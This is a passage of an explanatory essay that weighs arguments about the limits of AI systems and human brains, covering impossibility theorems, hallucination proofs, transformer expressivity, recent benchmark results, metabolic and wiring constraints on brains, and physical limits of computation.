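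Even if all this were right, it would only be a limit on imitating people. A chess program plays differently from a person, usually because it finds better moves. A machine could likewise be as intelligent as a person without behaving like one.

### Whether the proof is about people

The proof never uses any fact about human behaviour. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) considers this its central flaw. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the examples as a record of what people do, but the proof allows almost any source of data. Their theorem therefore establishes that every fast learning method fails on some source, but not that human behaviour is such a source.

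Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if it were sound, would also rule out things machines can already do. Every step of the proof still works if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The conclusion would then be that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. The same steps would also imply that a machine can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, although that only takes averaging the brightness of each picture's pixels and comparing the result with a fixed number.

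Human behaviour, like photographs, is highly structured. Chess players almost always make legal moves, and people writing English seldom produce random strings of letters. A learning method can exploit such structure through its inductive bias, the kinds of pattern it is built to detect. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet check every part of a picture for the same small patterns, which helps because a cat's ear looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right.

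Van Rooij and colleagues do require that a computer be able to generate the source's examples in polynomial time. According to Guerzhoy, their paper and van Rooij's public comments imply that this restriction is significant. He argues that it still allows sources unlike any person, including ones that produce gibberish, so it doesn't connect the theorem to people.

A better attempt to rescue the theorem might use the fact that people can follow algorithms. With enough paper, a person could carry out a cryptographic procedure that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody could learn the rule from the results. Some human behaviour would be unlearnable. But if the examples included the person's working, the rule might be easy to learn, and if they included a computer program for the procedure, a machine could run it. If the person used a secret key that never appeared in the examples, neither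 a machine nor another person could predict the results.

This objection seems to refute the claimed proof that human-level AI is infeasible. But as Guerzhoy stresses, it doesn't show that human-level AI is feasible. There may be no inductive bias that makes human behaviour learnable with feasible resources, or people may never discover one. A new proof would need a mathematical description of what people do, which nobody has.

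The dispute also explains how machines can do well on problems whose general form is intractable. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances in computing have brought most of the practical benefits that people expected if P equalled NP, without breaking cryptographic codes. Most problems that people want to solve have plenty of usable structure, whereas cryptographers choose problems that lack it.

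### Evolution and children as learners

Children learn to speak and to get on with other people in a few years, from a limited number of examples, so learning to behave like a human cannot be intractable for every learner. Cognitive scientists generally assume that human abilities are limited to what people can do in a realistic time with the resources they have, according to *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. A child would fail to learn from most of the sources that the Ingenia Theorem allows, but does learn from how people actually behave.

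Children start with a brain that evolution has prepared, which might be what makes the task manageable. The question is then how evolution produced such a brain. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that the Earth, a physical system, has produced creatures who use language. If producing such creatures is intractable when P and NP differ, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Perhaps we haven't noticed such an accident because only places where it happened have anyone to wonder about it. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P and NP differ than believe in the accident.

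A simpler response is to doubt that the task is intractable. Guerzhoy's dilemma also assumes that a computer can do what a physical process does without needing vastly more computing resources, which is a stronger claim than the physical Church-Turing thesis. Evolution did not produce human-level ability by copying human behaviour from examples, so its success does not directly contradict the Ingenia Theorem, but it does count against the broader claim that no feasible process can produce such ability.

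The computer scientist Leslie Valiant formalised the comparison between evolution and learning in *Evolvability* (2009). In his model, a genome encodes a rule for responding to conditions, and an ideal rule gives the best response to each condition. A genome's performance is how well its responses agree with the ideal ones, averaged over the conditions its carriers meet. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants. Selection favours variants that perform better or, if there are none, variants that perform about as well. A kind of rule is evolvable if this process comes close to the ideal in polynomial time.

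Suppose a bacterium has 20 sensors and should make an enzyme only when sensors 3 and 8 both detect something. A genome that requires sensors 3 and 5 is right more often than chance, and a mutation that replaces 5 with 8 makes it always right. Selection can find such rules because a partly correct rule does better than a wrong one. Valiant proved that rules requiring every sensor on some list to be active are evolvable if all combinations of sensor readings are equally common.

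He also proved that some rules are not evolvable. Suppose the bacterium should make the enzyme when an odd number of sensors in a certain group are active. There are about a million possible groups, and a rule based on any wrong group gives the right response exactly half the time, so selection cannot favor one wrong group over another. A computer given individual examples can find the right group by treating each example as an equation and solving the equations together. About 30 random examples are nearly always enough.

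In Valiant's model, every kind of rule that can evolve can also be learned from examples in polynomial time, but some kinds that can be learned cannot evolve. Evolution is thus a more limited form of learning than a machine's learning from examples. If human abilities are evolvable in this sense, a machine given examples of the right responses could learn them in polynomial time.

Nobody has shown that human abilities could evolve in polynomial time under Valiant's model. The model assumes one fixed ideal rule, while the best way for an early human to behave depended on what other humans were doing. Polynomial time can also be too long to be practical, and evolution took billions of years over countless organisms. Valiant's result makes it hard to argue that evolution can do something that learning machines can't, but it doesn't establish how much computation the machines would need.

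### Whether a language model must sometimes be wrong

Other theorems concern language models, neural networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models sometimes make up facts, which researchers call hallucination. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) reviews several arguments that hallucination is unavoidable in these models and adds another.

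In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu and colleagues (2024) define a hallucination as any model answer that differs from the true answer, which is given by some computable function. They prove that no computable model can match every such function. They number the models and the questions, then construct a function whose answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, whose answer to question 2 differs from the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 1 is then wrong on every question, and model 2 is wrong on every question except perhaps the first.

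This limit applies to every possible computer, but the same argument works for people. Given any list of people who answer every question, someone can define a "truth" that differs from each person's answers. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong on questions people ask. Karpowicz reports a proof by Suzuki and colleagues (2025) that hallucinations can become statistically negligible if the training data is good and plentiful enough. Both results can be true, because a model could be wrong about infinitely many questions that almost never come up.

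A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that claims it assigns a 70 per cent probability are true 70 per cent of the time. Kalai and Vempala (2024) used a statistical argument to show that such a model must hallucinate at a rate no lower than roughly the fraction of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. This applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from other facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and a calibrated model will make up birthdays at least about 20 per cent of the time.

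No reasoner, human or artificial, can work out a stranger's birthday without any information, but both can say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and decline the rest. It would never hallucinate, though it would not be much use as a general assistant. They blame hallucination partly on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, which teach a model to guess as a student does in an exam.

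Karpowicz's own theorems concern how a model combines what its parts have learned. He treats the parts as bidders in an auction, each trying to influence the answer. Suppose someone asks how a negotiation between two countries ended, and the model's training covered the fact that they discussed trade but not what they decided. The model can invent a treaty, falsely answer that it has no information about the talks, or describe the talks and state that it has no information about the outcome. The last answer is honest but may disappoint the person who asked.

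He proves that when the parts compete over a fact that they all hold, no way of combining them can do four desirable things at once: report their knowledge truthfully, add no confidence of its own, keep every relevant part contributing, and give the best answer that their knowledge supports. In a simplified example of added confidence, one part gives an answer a probability of 80 per cent and another gives it 60 per cent. Adding their scores, as networks commonly do, yields about 86 per cent. This is reasonable if the parts have independent evidence, but if both rely on the same evidence, the sum counts it twice.

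Karpowicz does not claim that the resulting answer must be false, since an overconfident answer can still be correct. The conflict depends on the question and on how one measures each part's contribution. The general idea also applies to people, since committee members who have all read the same newspaper can make one another too confident.

Some of this work explicitly includes people. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) derives a limit on language models from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but accepts that human mathematical reasoning has the same limit if it is also a finite system that follows formal rules. Without a reason to think people are exempt, none of these theorems establishes a limit that applies only to machines.

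### What a network can compute in one pass

Some limits apply to one design, not to machines in general. An early kind of language model, the n-gram model, predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words. Guerzhoy notes that such a model can't add every pair of whole numbers, because sufficiently long numbers don't fit in that span. More training or better data wouldn't remove this limit.

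Most current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to predict each small piece of text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that if the numbers inside a transformer have limited precision, a single pass can compute only what can be computed by a certain class of circuits whose number of layers stays fixed however long the input is. These circuits can do many things at once, but they cannot carry out an ever longer chain of steps in which each depends on the one before.

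Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone gives a long list of ways to rearrange them. Finding the final position of every cup seems to require following the rearrangements in order. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no circuit with a fixed number of layers can do this for lists of every length. If they are right, no transformer can do it in a single pass either.

A transformer can get around this limit by writing down the position of the cups after each rearrangement and reading its notes before taking the next step. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, under some technical assumptions, transformers that can write a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. The limit therefore applies only when the network must answer in a single pass. People have a similar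 limit, since nobody can find the coin by glancing at a list of a thousand rearrangements, but they can do it by writing down the positions as they work through the list.

A model that can represent a procedure may still fail to follow it reliably. In tests by researchers at Apple, language models failed at longer versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs one at a time. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concludes that nobody can trust such models to run algorithms as problems grow and become less like the training data. The shortest solution with twelve discs has 4,095 moves, and Marcus grants that some models could not have written out an answer that long, but he denies that this explains all of their failures. He also admits that people are poor at calculation. A short conventional program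 can list all the moves without a mistake, so this is a weakness of particular models rather than of machines in general.

Guerzhoy finds that many sceptical arguments depend on whether a model can learn an ability from a feasible amount of data. For example, LeCun argues that intelligent systems need world models, which are internal models of how the world behaves. Guerzhoy argues that a large enough network could probably represent a world model, so the question is whether it could learn one from text. No theorem has settled this, so the best evidence is what trained systems can do.

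### What trained systems have done

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which a player must work out the rules by acting. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

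That score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with another harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to manage the model's context. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between models. The higher score suggests that much of Astra's remaining shortfall came from the software around it, though features that suit one test may help less elsewhere. The foundation does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

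Progress in mathematics has been similar. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems. When it came out in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first was on 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43, but the removal of seven problems can't explain such a large gain. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the corrections addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, which shows that even experts find it hard to write reliable tests at this level.

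Landgrebe and Smith reject rising test scores as evidence that machines are approaching human intelligence. They argue that leaked answers, badly constructed tests and deliberate optimization for the tests have compromised prominent benchmarks. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, supports part of this argument. OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also examined in detail 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Leaks raise scores, while faulty checks lower them. These faults are a reason to distrust particular scores, but they do not show that models lack the abilities being tested.

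These results count against the conclusion that systems trained by current methods can't get much further. In September 2026 Astra solved most of a set of tasks of which the best system in March had solved almost none, and its designers did not need to copy human behaviour perfectly. The results don't refute the Ingenia Theorem, which is about behaving like a person rather than solving problems.

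Tests with clear right answers may still be a poor guide to performance on work that includes deciding what counts as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. The study covered only two papers and did not test Astra, which came out later.

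## What limits the power of a brain

Most of the arguments so far concern possible limits on machines. Rees argues instead that chemistry and metabolism limit the power of brains, and that humans may be close to that limit. Biologists have measured several of these constraints. All of them are limits of resources, but some come from neurons themselves and others from what human ancestors ate, how women give birth or how human brains happen to be organized.

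### Energy and food

An adult human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but uses 20 to 25 per cent of the body's energy at rest. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, the share is about 8 per cent in monkeys and apes, and 3 to 4 per cent in most mammals. Estimates for newborn babies range from 65 per cent, in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, to 87 per cent.

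The energy a brain uses depends mainly on its number of neurons. Rodent and primate brains use about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, whatever their size. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so it needs about 516 kilocalories a day, or about 25 watts. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* treats that number of neurons as enough to explain why the human brain uses such a large share of the body's energy. A rodent brain of the same size would have about a tenth as many neurons.

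The brain uses much of its energy to send signals. When an impulse passes along a nerve fibre, the voltage across the fibre's membrane collapses, and the cell has to restore it. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, treated the membrane as a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. One millimetre of insulated fibre has a capacitance of about 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads and a voltage of 0.11 volts, so recharging it takes ½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.11², or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. If impulses use 10 of the brain's 25 watts, they can travel a combined distance of at most 2 × 10¹⁵ millimetres a second. Merkle assumed that an impulse meets about one synapse, a junction between neurons, in each millimetre, which gives a maximum of about 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations a second. He chose figures that underestimate the energy impulses use, so the true number is probably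 lower, but the distance between synapses is a rough guess.

Animals have to find the food to pay for all this. Gorillas can grow three times as heavy as people but have only about a third as many neurons, and Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, argue that they can't afford more. In 11 primate species, heavier animals took in more energy per hour of feeding, but their intake rose only with about the square root of their weight. A body's needs rise faster than that. For a primate that weighs M kilograms and has N billion neurons, the hours it must feed each day, H, follow from

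H × 25.4 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6 × N

A primate's food has to supply the energy its body and brain use. A gorilla that weighs 125 kilograms and has 33 billion neurons needs about 2,800 kilocalories a day and gets about 320 an hour, so it has to feed for 8.8 hours. A 70-kilogram primate with 86 billion neurons needs about 2,200 kilocalories but gets only about 240 an hour, so it would have to feed for more than nine hours. Gorillas feed for about eight hours a day on average and sometimes for ten. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel conclude that a large ape on raw food can't have both a large body and a human number of neurons, and that *Homo erectus* probably escaped this trade-off by cooking.

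Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues dispute this in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (2016). Their model lets early humans get more energy per hour by foraging better, regardless of body weight. In it, a gorilla that slimmed from 110 to 100 kilograms could support about 60 billion neurons on the food that had supported 33 billion. The gorilla still trades body mass for neurons, but it gives up only a little. They also point out that the earliest clear evidence of people controlling fire dates from about 790,000 years ago, roughly a million years after *Homo erectus* appeared. National Geographic raised a further doubt. Gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which provide few calories for the effort, so a move to meat might have supplied the energy for larger brains without any cooking.

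The two sides disagree about how human ancestors met the energy needs of their neurons, but on either account the limit depended on diet. It hardly applies to people with plenty of food, since doubling the number of neurons in a human brain would require another 516 kilocalories a day, about as much as a 100-gram bar of milk chocolate contains.

A larger brain would also produce more heat, which the blood has to carry away. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, in *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, estimate that blood vessels fill about a fourteenth of the brain, and that this share doubles whenever the brain's diameter doubles. After three doublings, vessels would fill more than half the brain, but the space left for everything else would still be about 250 times what it is now. Other problems would arise long before the brain reached that size.

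### Wiring

A neuron sends signals along a fibre called an axon, which may end nearby or on the far side of the brain. Among most mammals, species with larger brains have larger neurons, which lie further apart and need longer axons to reach one another. Signals therefore take longer to arrive, and crossing an elephant's brain takes them more than 100 times as long as crossing a honeybee's.

Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster. Thick axons also take up space, which pushes everything else further apart. The neuroscientist Jan Karbowski gives the example of the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain. If it thickened enough, as the brain grew, to keep the halves equally well connected with no added delay, it would force them so far apart that the benefit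 would disappear.

Cochrane and colleagues calculate the gain from wider axons, assuming, more generously, that doubling an axon's width doubles its speed. If every axon in the brain became twice as wide, and the brain had four times its present volume, its diameter would grow by a factor of the cube root of four, or about 1.59. Signals would go twice as fast but travel 1.59 times as far, so the net gain in speed would be only about 26 per cent. The extra blood vessels would reduce this to about 15 per cent.

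Large brains save wiring by having fewer long connections. Neurons that do similar work sit together in clusters, with many links inside each cluster and few between them. This arrangement doesn't make an animal smarter. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but cows are probably no smarter, according to Scientific American.

Primates have partly avoided the problem, because most of their neurons stay small as their brains get larger. An owl monkey has about twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice as many neurons. In rodents, doubling the brain's mass adds only 60 per cent more neurons. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and weighs 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent brain with that many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms. About 16 billion of the human neurons are in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking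 neurons in the human neocortex* calls this the highest number recorded for any mammal, including elephants and whales, whose brains are far larger.

This is a reason to be cautious about every estimate of the upper limit for brains. Someone who had carefully measured only rodents would have concluded that a brain like ours would be too large for a human body.

### Noise in thin fibres

If neurons and axons were smaller, a brain could fit more of them closer together, but random noise stops them from shrinking much further. Axons carry impulses using ion channels, proteins in the membrane that open to let charged atoms through. These channels are so small that the random jostling of molecules at body temperature can open them. A thick axon has many channels, so one accidental opening makes no difference, but in a very thin axon it can set off an impulse that the neuron never sent.

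Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, worked out with colleagues how thin an axon can be. He told Scientific American that axons become impossibly noisy at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). In a 2005 paper, he, Faisal and White put the limit lower, at an inner diameter of about 100 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second.

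Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but opening them to send an impulse would take more energy. The limit comes from the channel proteins, so it applies to any brain that uses similar channels, including a bee's or a person's. It restricts how tightly neurons can pack together, but not how many a brain can have.

### Childbirth

Many anthropologists have held that the pelvis limits the size of a baby's head. They argue that walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, so human babies have to be born early, with brains less than a third of their adult size. Dunsworth and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, proposed that the limit is the mother's energy instead. Late in pregnancy a woman uses about twice as much energy as she does at rest, which is close to the most people can sustain for months. A fetus that stayed in the womb longer would soon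 need more than she could supply. By their calculation, a pelvis about three centimetres wider would let through a baby whose brain was as fully grown as a newborn chimpanzee's, and some women have a pelvis that wide.

Warrener and colleagues (2015) tested part of the older view by measuring how much energy people used in walking and running, and found that a wider pelvis did not increase it. But the pelvis may affect walking in other ways. Xu and colleagues (2025) examined scans of more than 30,000 people and found that those with larger birth canals tended to walk more slowly.

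Both explanations concern the brain's size at birth, but the brain more than triples in size afterwards. A child's brain could end up larger by growing faster or for longer after birth, and a caesarean section bypasses the pelvis. Childbirth therefore doesn't set the size at which a brain stops working well, though it may well have affected how human brains evolved.

### Ten bits a second

A large brain might still be slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated how many bits of information people handle each second when they act. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Meister told The Transmitter that one can think of the rate as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

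A very fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random characters.

People seem to process information slowly even when finger speed doesn't matter. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without seeing it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one of them takes 65 bits. A record holder studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds before he started turning it, which is about 12 bits a second. The record for memorizing a shuffled pack of cards corresponds to about 18 bits a second, and the record for memorizing strings of binary digits to about 5. The highest figures in Zheng and Meister's survey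 are for reading and recognizing objects, at between 28 and 50 bits a second.

People act on about 10 bits of information a second, which is about as much as a single neuron in the cortex can transmit. The six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, roughly a hundred million times as much.

Critics object mainly to what the estimate leaves out. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it ignores the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer, objects that laboratory tasks reduce a rich experience to a simple decision. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*,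 notes that someone who turns one face of a Rubik's cube has to coordinate many muscles and correct the grip by touch, but that only the choice of turn counts towards the 10 bits. He considers it an open question whether the brain also contains a much faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches behaviour. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador accepts the speed limit and told Scientific American that perhaps no neural engineering can get around it.

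The estimate is a poor measure of how intelligent people are. Suppose a chess player has 32 legal moves to choose from. Picking one conveys at most 5 bits, whether the move is brilliant or terrible. A grandmaster and a beginner who each take ten seconds a move therefore both produce at most half a bit a second. The grandmaster plays better because of the thinking that comes before the move, which the bit count doesn't measure.

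A low rate restricts how much anyone can learn. A person who took in 10 bits a second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses could hold about 10,000 times as much information as people ever get from their genes and senses together. If they are right, storage does not limit how much people learn, although the brain may need much of the spare capacity because it stores things inefficiently. Unconscious learning might also add more than they allow for.

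Much of the gap in speed between the eye and thought arises because the eye handles a million signals in parallel, while people think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Zheng and Meister do not blame noisy neurons for the slowness. A single fibre in the optic nerve can signal when something appears to within a thousandth of a second. They suggest instead that people think about one thing at a time because the first brains steered small animals towards food. An animal can go in only one direction at once, so it had no use for two plans at the same time. This explanation is speculative, but the eye shows that neurons can work in parallel on a large scale, so the speed limit on thinking seems to come from how the brain is organized.

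### Estimates of the largest useful brain

Cochrane and colleagues combined several of these constraints and concluded that the human brain is within 10 to 20 per cent of its absolute maximum. This is one of the most direct statements of Rees's "maybe", so its assumptions matter.

They define an intelligent system as one that compares its present situation with its memories, and they count it as more intelligent if it compares more memories in less time. A signal must be able to reach every synapse in the brain. If each synapse has many connections, the signal needs few steps to get everywhere, but the connections take up room and make the brain larger. If each has few connections, the brain is compact but the signal needs many steps. They compare three brains with 10¹⁵ synapses each, and allow two thousandths of a second for each step:

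| Brain | Connections per synapse | Steps | Time spent at synapses | Diameter | Time to cross the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest connections | 2 | 50 | 100 ms | 1.25 cm | 1 ms |
| Human | 10,000 | 4 | about 10 ms | 10 cm | 10 ms |
| Everything connected | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 2 ms | 100 m | 10,000 ms |

The human brain does best because it balances the two delays. The comparison gives a plausible reason why neurons have thousands of connections rather than two or a trillion, but it is much weaker evidence that the brain could not be better.

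Cochrane and colleagues' own graph puts the human brain 20 to 30 per cent below the best possible performance, which a brain of about twice the present volume would reach. They discount this because the gain would be small and a heavier brain would be more easily injured by knocks to the head. They also mention that Neanderthals had brain cavities up to 20 per cent larger than ours, so a brain of that size can work. And they repeat the myth that people use less than 10 per cent of their mental capacity, which, if true, would be hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

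A more serious problem is that their definition of intelligence deliberately leaves out how cleverly the brain chooses a response. By that definition, Einstein would be exactly as intelligent as anyone else with the same number of synapses and equally fast axons.

Michel Hofman, a Dutch neuroscientist, reached a much higher figure in *Evolution of the human brain* (2014). He extrapolated from how the proportions of cell bodies and wiring change as primate brains get larger, and estimated that processing power would peak at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times that of a human brain. Beyond that, the added wiring would reduce processing power by more than the added neurons increased it. His estimate assumes that a larger brain would follow the same pattern as existing primate brains, but rodent brains already follow a different one.

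The two estimates disagree about how much larger a brain could usefully be, and neither measures how much more intelligent its owner would be. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, he said it was more likely that each addition to a brain brings less benefit than the one before.

### Evidence of room to spare

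People differ greatly in what they can do, although their brains are similar in size and made of the same kinds of cell. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores, which means volume accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. How efficiently the brain is wired may account for some of the rest. Scientific American describes a 2014 study by Emiliano Santarnecchi in which people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. It also describes a smaller study, of 29 people, in which those with faster communication between areas had better working memory. Neither study shows that the wiring caused the difference.

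The average human brain performs well below what is possible for a brain of its size, since some people with brains no larger do much better. This doesn't show that anyone could do better than the best people, who might already be at the limit.

The physicist Stephen Hsu used genetics to argue that they are nowhere near it. In *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (2014), he pointed out that thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, each by a tiny amount, and that their effects seem mostly to add up. He concluded that a person with the favourable version of every variant might be about 100 standard deviations above average, with an IQ of more than 1,000. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread, and on an IQ test it is 15 points.)

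A simplified model shows where such a huge number comes from. Suppose 10,000 variants matter equally, and a coin toss decides whether a person gets the favourable version of each. People would have 5,000 favourable versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The luckiest of eight billion people would have about 5,300, barely more than half, which is a little over six standard deviations above average. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average.

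The model shows that ordinary reproduction produces only a small part of the range that human genes allow. It is uncertain whether the variants' effects would keep adding up across that range, because geneticists have measured them only in people with a fairly ordinary mixture. Height also depends on thousands of variants with small effects, and its standard deviation is about 7 centimetres, so the same reasoning would predict people nearly nine metres tall. People that tall could not stand up, because weight grows faster than the strength of bones. The constraints on energy, wiring and noise might limit intelligence in a similar way, and some variants that improve test scores may do harm elsewhere in the body.

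An IQ of 1,000 also has no clear meaning, because it doesn't correspond to any particular ability. IQ scores place people relative to others who took the same test, and nobody has ever been more than a few standard deviations from the average.

Breeding experiments suggest that selection can still push a trait far beyond its natural range. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chickens from a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks, the modern birds weighed more than four times as much. Hsu cites the growth of chickens as an example of what selection can do. Modern meat chickens are also prone to lameness and heart failure, so they illustrate the objection too. A person several standard deviations beyond anyone now living seems biologically possible, but there is no good evidence that 100 standard deviations is.

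### Limits of neurons and limits of human brains

Rees's claim that organic brains have a ceiling is well supported if it is about neurons. Impulses use energy, they travel at metres per second, and the channels that carry them become unreliable in very thin fibres. Any brain made of neurons will have these limits, whatever its size or species. His suggestion that humans may be close to the ceiling is much less well supported, because several constraints on human brains have little to do with the properties of neurons. Food supply, the pelvis and the habit of thinking about one thing at a time could all change while the neurons stayed the same.

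Cochrane and colleagues think that changing the brain's biology would achieve little. They argue that to make people ten times better at processing information, genetic engineers would have to speed up axons and synapses, shorten the impulses, and improve energy supply and heat removal, all at once. That may be right for the speed of a single signal. But a primate brain has many times more neurons than a rodent brain of the same weight would have, and primates did not need faster impulses or a new kind of cell to get them. Better organization might bring further gains that a calculation about signal speed would not include.

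The most appealing change to the human brain would be to let it pursue several trains of thought at once. Meister said that if people could think 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits a second, the gap between how much information they sense and how much they use would be much smaller. Nothing known about energy, wiring or noise rules out such a brain, but he said almost nothing is known about why human brains can't already do this.

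## What limits a silicon machine, and what more computation buys

Rees claims that brains have a limit and that silicon computers have no comparable one. But computers also use energy, give off heat and take time to send signals, and the laws of physics limit their performance. Rees's argument can allow for these limits as long as they are well above those of neurons. It also depends on more processing producing more intelligence, which he takes for granted.

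### The energy it takes to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information releases heat. Suppose a computer resets a bit to 0, whatever it was before. Two possible states, 0 and 1, become one. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that the basic laws of physics never merge two states like this, so the information has to go somewhere. If it doesn't go into another part of the memory, it goes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least heat that erasing one bit can release is

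E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A device that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The formula doesn't depend on the material, so at the same temperature it limits neurons and silicon equally.

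The bound applies only to erasing bits. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, loses information because an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs. A Toffoli gate, which has three inputs, avoids this by passing the first two through unchanged and flipping the third only if the first two are both 1. When the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs, and all the inputs can still be worked out from the outputs. In 1973 Bennett showed that reversible gates like this can carry out every computation, so in principle a computer need not erase anything as it works.

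Today's processors are a long way from this. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), many of them discard as much as one bit at every gate. Sandberg points out in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999) that a reversible computer would also need some energy to correct errors. Nobody knows whether engineers could build one fast enough to be useful for AI.

### Speed, size and distance

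Quantum mechanics sets a separate limit on speed. A system with energy E takes at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. Lloyd used this limit to calculate the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. If it could use all the energy in its mass, which is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², it could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the work among many processors wouldn't change the total, because each would have less energy and run more slowly.

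Lloyd stresses that nobody may ever reach this limit. The computer would have to hold together while containing 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, about the energy that 21 megatons of TNT release. Computers made of molecules have a much lower limit, which Sandberg puts at about 10¹⁵ changes of state a second, because faster changes would involve enough energy to break the chemical bonds. That is still about half a million times the clock speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres.

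The speed of light also limits how far apart the pieces of a fast computer can be. The H100's clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, and light travels 16 centimetres between ticks. Light takes about 3.3 millionths of a second, or some 6,000 ticks, to cross a data centre one kilometre wide.

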